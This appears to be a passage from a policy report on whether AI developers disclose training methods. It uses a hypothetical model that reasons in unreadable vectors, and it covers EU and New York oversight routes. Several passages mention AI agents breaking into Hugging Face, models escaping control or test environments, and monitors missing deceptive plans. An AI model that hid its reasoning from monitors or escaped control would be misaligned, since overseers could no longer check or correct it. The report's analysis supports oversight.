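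OpenAI also let Redwood Research see a draft before publication, so readers got the company's own assessment and an outside one, which they don't usually get with a system card.

Anthropic gave the share of reasoning exposed, which helps researchers judge how large its error was, while OpenAI gave more evidence about whether its error had changed the models' behaviour. Researchers would want both from each company, and would also want to know what kind of reasoning the graders had marked down.

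### Whether any law required these disclosures

No law clearly required either company to tell the public. The EU Code might have required them to tell the AI Office, but not the public. SB 53 does not require companies to describe rewards, and New York's RAISE Act had not taken effect.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements could still have put some pressure on a company that had cited ungraded reasoning as a safeguard to publish a correction. But the company could instead drop the claim from its next document. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have presented its disclosure as a legal obligation.

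### How companies change their published promises

A company that promises in its safety framework not to grade a model's chain of thought can later change the framework, so outsiders need to be able to tell when the company has weakened its promise.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive frameworks and compared the changes with the companies' announcements and changelogs. In these accounts, the companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% of them even in general terms.

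Suppose a company replaces "training will never score the chain of thought" with "we aim to avoid scoring the chain of thought". If it announces only that it has "updated our commitments on monitoring", readers learn the subject of the change but not that the promise is weaker. Zhu would count this change in the 64% but not in the 30%. If the company doesn't mention monitoring at all, Zhu would count the change in both.

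Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of these changes unclear, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. They may have done so to avoid drawing attention to bad news, although the figures alone do not show intent.

The percentages depend on many judgements about what counts as a material change. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Later checks also used language models, so no second person coded the changes independently. The study does not cover system cards or assess whether any company broke the law.

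The clearest accounts were redlines, which mark every change in the text. Anthropic has published one for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these in full, and it showed all five material changes. Anthropic is less open about its Frontier Compliance Framework. It publishes a changelog covering four versions but has withdrawn the first three from its website, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

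SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, but not a list of the changes. Zhu argues that the law should also require the list. A list would make it much easier to notice that a company had dropped a promise about training, though it would not help if the company had never made one.

### Whether disclosure changed after the laws took effect

The Transparency Index is too early to measure the laws' effects, so its results are best read as a baseline. Companies chose the models in May 2025 and finished responding to their scores in September, and the index was published on 9 December, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The EU's duties began on 2 August 2025, near the end of the assessment, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

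Since then, the laws have clearly affected some documents. Zhu points out that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework uses almost the same words as SB 53 where the company promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk named in the EU Code, to its safety framework. These changes affect how companies describe risks and revise policies, but reveal nothing about how they train their models.

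Companies' responses to California's data law, AB 2013, show that a new disclosure duty can produce little information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the brief statement Google published to comply, which covers all its generative AI services, from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini. A reader can't use it to tell how one model's training differed from another's.

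The disclosures about graded reasoning are the best evidence that companies now reveal more about their methods. Both companies made important disclosures after SB 53 took effect, but the law may not have been the cause. OpenAI had built a tool that found the problem, and outside researchers were already interested in whether written reasoning could be trusted. Companies may also be disclosing more because they check more carefully or have made more mistakes, rather than because they have become more open.

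A fair comparison would need similar companies that the laws do not cover. Few exist at the frontier, because most leading developers sell their models in both the EU and California. Comparing signatories of the EU Code with other companies would not solve this problem, because companies chose whether to sign.

The Index's researchers expect their next edition to show more openness about training data, and they matched their questions to the EU's template for data summaries. They made no such prediction about training methods. Repeating the questions on stages and objectives would at least show whether more companies answer them. To learn whether companies also disclose how they treat chains of thought, the researchers would have to add a question about what the graders could see.

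## Whether confidential disclosure helps independent alignment researchers

In the test case, the AI Office receives the fullest account of how the company trained its model, but must keep the trade secrets in it confidential. A sceptic could conclude that the filing does nothing for alignment research outside the companies. Researchers can adapt their work to a new training method only if they know that a developer is using it, and Article 78 of the AI Act and the exemptions from public records laws in California and New York keep confidential filings from them. On this argument, even a complete filing does not help them directly.

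The first step is a little too strong. Academics had published designs for models that loop their vectors before the press reported on GPT-6 Astra, so anyone could have started working on ways to monitor them. But a group with three people and one grant has to choose among many methods, and it will choose better if it knows which ones leading companies use in their products.

Researchers choosing a topic need to know only that at least one leading developer trains models to reason in vectors. To test a particular model for hidden faults, they need to know that this model has a loop and what its training rewarded. If an official published one sentence about the loop without naming the developer, that would help researchers choose a topic but not test the model.

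Even if the sceptic is right, confidential disclosure may still help independent researchers indirectly. Officials can let selected researchers read a filing, publish something based on it, or act on it themselves.

### The EU's scientific panel

A few independent alignment researchers may be able to read confidential filings as members of the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the EU's AI Office. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve for two years and cannot work for a model provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

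The European Commission's list of panel members includes Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of these countries gets at least one seat if it has a suitable applicant. Eleven of the 60 members come from other countries, one fewer than the rules allow. Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, had feared in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national quotas would fill the panel with generalists. Zenner wanted people with direct experience of testing models from outside the companies, which Hobbhahn has.

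Members do not automatically see companies' files. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how they can ask for information:

1. The member leading a particular task, called the rapporteur, explains why the panel needs the information.
2. At least a third of the members, which means 20 people, support the request.
3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
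4. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission sends the provider a request for information.
5. The AI Office shows the answer to the rapporteur and the members assigned to help, normally two.

Twenty members must join in requesting a company's account of its training, and normally only three of them can read it. Those three must first declare that they will use it only for the stated purpose, and the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk of leaks.

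All members have signed a declaration of confidentiality, so none of the three could publish what they read. Reading the company's file might also restrict their other work. Suppose one of them already studies looped models and reads the file in October 2027. If she finds a weakness in such models a month later, the company may suspect that she took the idea from its file, even if it came from published papers. A researcher who had never seen the file could publish the same result without worrying about that suspicion.

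The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must approve it. Most of the 31 members needed to approve it would therefore have to rely on an account from colleagues who had read the file.

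An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or require safety measures. It can also lead the Commission to designate a model below the usual threshold as having systemic risk. The later version of the test-case model trained with only 9×10^24 operations could be designated this way, and its provider would then owe a Model Report if it had signed the Code. None of this requires telling the public how the company trained the model.

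The panel's opinions and recommendations are more useful to outsiders, because the Commission must publish them unless they would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The panel could recommend, for example, that companies run a particular test on any model with unreadable reasoning. It can also hold a hearing if at least three members ask for one, and the Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions. An independent researcher could give evidence at a hearing on looped models and read the panel's conclusions, though nobody there could confirm which company's file had prompted the hearing.

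The panel has barely begun to use these powers. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether models can still be monitored, and AI systems that improve themselves. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions were about the recent incidents, and none that the Commission describes was about training methods. At the panel's meeting on 23 November, members were still discussing the scope of their first projects, and the Commission mentions no alert.

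### Experts who test models for the Commission

Experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92 could learn more than panel members who read a file. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission to demand source code, weights and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the experts were testing.

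The Commission can also demand access to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running. For a looped model, that state includes the vectors. An expert could record the vector after each of the 300 steps, alter one halfway through, and see whether the final answer changes. If it does, the model was probably using that vector to reach its answer. Researchers who can only send questions to the finished product cannot do this experiment.

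Employee-level access could also reveal what training rewarded, since engineers on a training team can normally open the code that calculates the reward. But the regulation still refers to access to the model and its elements, so a company could object that old training logs and graders are not part of the finished model. The new rules do not clearly settle this.

The Commission can choose these experts through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object that an expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

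The rule on contracts could exclude some of the best candidates. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, so it could still appoint METR. The company under investigation would then have a reason to object.

Experts must protect business secrets and other sensitive information, so they would find it hard to publish any finding that depended on the loop. Accounts of the Commission's enforcement up to early December 2026 describe requests for information but no evaluations of this kind.

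### Evaluators whom the company chooses

The Code of Practice generally requires companies to involve independent outside evaluators in testing models with systemic risk. The company selects the evaluators, so the Commission has no need to share a confidential filing with them. They may learn about the training method from the company if they need it for their tests.

Under the Code, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release, including its chains of thought where they are available. This could help alignment researchers a great deal with an ordinary reasoning model, but with the looped model they could still have almost no reasoning to read, even if the company gave them everything it has in words.

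Evaluators' freedom to publish depends largely on their agreements with the company. Outside researchers have learned more from Redwood Research's published review of OpenAI's accidental grading than from any published result of a confidential filing so far, and Redwood needed OpenAI's invitation to do that review.

A company can also choose evaluators who are unlikely to cause trouble. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, which it discussed at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office says its October report on the workshop reflects its current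 view, which may change. Such scores could make an evaluator's public conclusions easier to trust, but they would not entitle anyone else to see the evidence.

### Public work based on confidential information

Officials can use what they learn from a confidential disclosure without naming the company. After reading about the loop, the AI Office could commission and publish a test of how well models solve long problems without writing anything down. Researchers would then have good reason to think that the problem arose in practice, and they could run the test on every model they could buy access to, including the looped one.

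The Commission already pays outsiders to develop tools of this general kind. In late 2025 it awarded contracts to METR, to the testing company EquiStamp, and to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The Irish Times reports that the work will help officials judge the risk of models evading human control. But the Commission awarded the contracts months before it could compel companies to hand over documents, so they do not show that confidential filings have influenced research. Other outside researchers will benefit only if the tools become public.

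New York's AI oversight office, DIGIT, could warn in its annual report that at least one developer had started training models to reason without words. The report will be public, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, so researchers could use the warning to choose what to study, and journalists might start asking companies about it.

The RAISE Act covers few developers, however, so such a warning is hard to keep anonymous. If only four companies had released new models that year, readers might guess which one DIGIT meant. A cautious official might therefore leave the observation out to protect the company's trade secrets.

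### New York's research centre

On 10 November 2026, New York launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. Its researchers will test AI systems and study their risks. More than 80 scientists from the state will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital and will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

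The centre's researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Reviewing companies' frameworks will give them little more, since companies have to publish those anyway. The researchers could notice that a company had made no promise about grading chains of thought and suggest that DIGIT ask why, but they would learn the answer only if the company agreed to answer and DIGIT could share it with them.

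DIGIT may send its confidential summaries of internal risk to other government authorities. It is unclear whether a research centre at a state university could count as one, and officials may hesitate to give commercially sensitive documents to dozens of academics. Even if DIGIT did share the summaries, they need not mention how a company trained its model.

The centre could still do valuable work without confidential information. According to CBS News, co-chair Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech hopes to find ways to stop AI agents escaping from test environments and to understand new kinds of failure. With enough computing power, the centre's researchers could train their own small looped models, plant faults in the rewards and try to detect those faults from the vectors. Unlike officials bound by secrecy, they should find it easy to publish these experiments, but they would have to guess whether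 their small models resemble the ones that companies sell.

### Sharing reports between states

Narayan proposes that states share confidential reports on frontier AI safety through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would give more people access to the reports, but only officials. Narayan argues that some of the worst risks may appear before a model is released to the public, because companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face break-in were copies of an unreleased research model.

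Sharing could help a regulator with few technical staff, since an expert in one state might recognise a problem that another state had missed. States might also find that a company had given them different accounts of the same model, and ask it to explain. But SB 53's sharing provision does not mention California's summaries of internal risk, so New York would probably contribute more of these than it received. The platform would help outside researchers only if better-informed officials acted on the reports or published something. No state is yet known to have adopted the proposal.

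### Whether regulators can use what they receive

Most of these routes depend on officials who can recognise that a training method is unusual and understand why it matters. In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity skills are less directly useful for judging whether a reward might teach a model to hide its plans than for investigating break-ins.

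At the end of July, the EU announced another 38 staff for the AI Office. Financial Express reports that the Commission also introduced a tool that lets technology workers report possible breaches confidentially, and that officials can interview employees during investigations. An interview with an engineer could reveal more about a training method than a short written answer, if the official knew what to ask.

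New York started much later. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Spangler describes him as a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. Staff with AI and cybersecurity experience from the state's Department of Financial Services were already helping to prepare for the new law, and DIGIT planned to hire more people within months. DIGIT may not be able to assess a new form of reinforcement learning until well after it can check that companies have filed their documents.

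The EU also had trouble getting access to models. As of May 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview but had not been able to test the model, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body to have tested Mythos directly. Anthropic soon offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency too, but EU officials had depended on the company's goodwill.

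The Commission has been able to demand access since August, so the situation in May is a poor guide to its present legal powers. It does suggest how little practice officials had with the most advanced models when those powers began. Testing a model would not have told them everything they needed to know about its training. For example, ordinary tests would probably not have revealed that Anthropic had accidentally graded some of Mythos's reasoning.

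Officials also struggle to get a complete picture from what companies send them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's incidents before making them public, but the Commission learned of other cases from the press. According to ECO, Virkkunen also knew of incidents at other companies. Officials who have trouble keeping count of break-ins may easily miss a sentence about vectors in a long report.

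### A law that gives researchers access to company data

An EU law already entitles some independent researchers to companies' internal data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets approved researchers, called "vetted researchers", study the risks these services pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Article 40 does not give them a right to know how a company trained an AI model.

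A researcher who wants a platform's data applies to a national regulator and explains why she needs it. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that she can keep the data secure. The regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the final decision. For many of the largest American platforms, that country is Ireland. If the regulator approves her, it orders the platform to provide the data.

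The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give the researcher what she needs, and the regulator then decides. The researcher has to make her results public free of charge.

The law came into force in November 2022, but researchers could not use the procedure for internal data until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The early enforcement cases concerned a simpler right in the same article, which covers data that are already public on a platform. The Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. Those cases show that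 a right of access can be enforced, but they provide little evidence of how well the procedure for internal data works.

Much of this could apply to AI models. A regulator would decide who qualified, so a company could not admit only friendly researchers. Researchers could challenge a company's vague trade secret claims before someone who could overrule them. Disclosing training methods also raises fewer privacy problems than disclosing platform data, because a description of a reward usually contains no personal information.

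The duty to publish would be harder to copy. A researcher can analyse a million posts and publish a percentage without revealing any one of them. But if she learns that a model reasons in vectors, that fact may be both her most important finding and the company's secret. A law could let her publish her test results and leave out the model's design. For example, she might report that a monitor missed 40% of the deceptive plans she planted, without explaining how the model stores them. Readers would know that the monitor was weak but might not be able to work out why.

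Researchers also have to know what to request. Anyone can assume that a video platform keeps records of which videos it recommends, but an alignment researcher may not know that a model has a loop. The Digital Services Act's detailed rules address this partly by requiring platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. Developers could likewise publish the headings of their technical documentation. A researcher who saw a heading such as "Reasoning between words" would know what to request, although a company could choose a vaguer heading.

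Delay would be another problem. A researcher who applied on the day a model was released might wait months for a decision, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. The research would still be useful if the new model used the same training method.

### The case for confidential filing

Defenders of confidential filing can reply that its main purpose is to help regulators act, which doesn't require publicity. Under the July 2026 rules, the Commission can order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. If a confidential filing showed that the company's only check on its model was an unreliable classifier, the Commission could make the public safer by demanding a better one before any outside researcher had heard of the loop.

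A confidential filing can be useful to officials, but they still have to judge how dangerous unreadable reasoning is and what would count as a better check. Much of the evidence for those judgments comes from research, and outsiders will do less of the relevant research if they don't know which methods matter. Secrecy may therefore weaken the advice regulators rely on.

Confidentiality may also lead companies to write fuller filings. A company that has to describe its training on a public website will probably ask its lawyers to remove anything useful to a rival. It has less reason to do so when only officials can read the description. The EU Code also does not let it redact trade secrets from a Model Report. This argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it because they cannot compare the confidential version with the public one. Confidentiality also does not guarantee candour, as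 the Commission's trouble with incident reports and California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas suggest.

The most serious argument against publication is that publishing a safety problem could make it more common. Suppose the loop halves the computation needed for each answer. If the company explained how to train it, competitors would save money by copying it, and more models would have reasoning that nobody could read. Even confirming that the method worked in a commercial model might persuade rivals to invest in it.

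The strength of the case for secrecy depends on how much the public would learn. The basic idea of the loop is already public, and press reports about Astra may have encouraged competitors to try it. Confirming the reports would add something, but much less than publishing a working recipe. Disclosing whether training scored the model's reasoning would be safer still. The arguments for secrecy justify keeping the details of a new method confidential, but they give much weaker support for withholding one sentence that would let researchers prepare for it.

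### What an outside researcher would know about the test case

The table compares an ordinary independent researcher with a member of the scientific panel assigned to a relevant task. It applies to a developer that has signed the Code, publishes only what the laws require, and has no staff in the EU using the model before release.

| Date | Independent researcher | Panel member assigned to the task |
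|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027: training ends | Perhaps that a very large model is coming, from the Commission's list | The same |
| 1 March 2027: staff start using the model | Nothing about the method | Nothing about the method, unless the AI Office has asked |
| April to June 2027: New York and California receive their first risk summaries | Nothing about the method | Nothing, since the summaries go to American officials |
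| 1 September 2027: sales begin | Intended uses, a risk summary, the main sources of data, and whatever testing reveals | Possibly the method, if the AI Office has received the full report and shares it |
| 22 September 2027: latest date for the full Model Report | Perhaps a hint in a public summary | Possibly the method, with the same condition |
| During 2028 | Perhaps an anonymous remark in New York's first annual report, or an auditor's conclusion | Possibly further details, if the panel has requested them |

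From 1 September, the researcher can buy access to the model and look for signs that it is looped. A looped model might pause for longer before answering a hard question than an easy one. But so does a model that writes a long chain of thought hidden from customers, as many companies' models do. If the company charged separately for hidden text, the bill could help her tell the two apart. A correct answer to a long calculation, with no charge for hidden text, would suggest that the model had worked it out some other way.

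She could publish her suspicion, and other researchers could repeat the test, but the company could decline to confirm it, as OpenAI has done with the reports about Astra. Even if she demonstrated the loop convincingly, she would not learn from this that training had rewarded only correct answers, or that nobody had scored the vectors. She would have to test for many possible faults without knowing which ones the training made likely.

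In the variant with 6×10^25 operations, she would have less to work with on the day of release, because California and New York would not require a transparency report on the model. She would still get a summary of the training data under the EU's rules. The panel member could still read the Model Report under the same conditions, but could not tell her what it contained.
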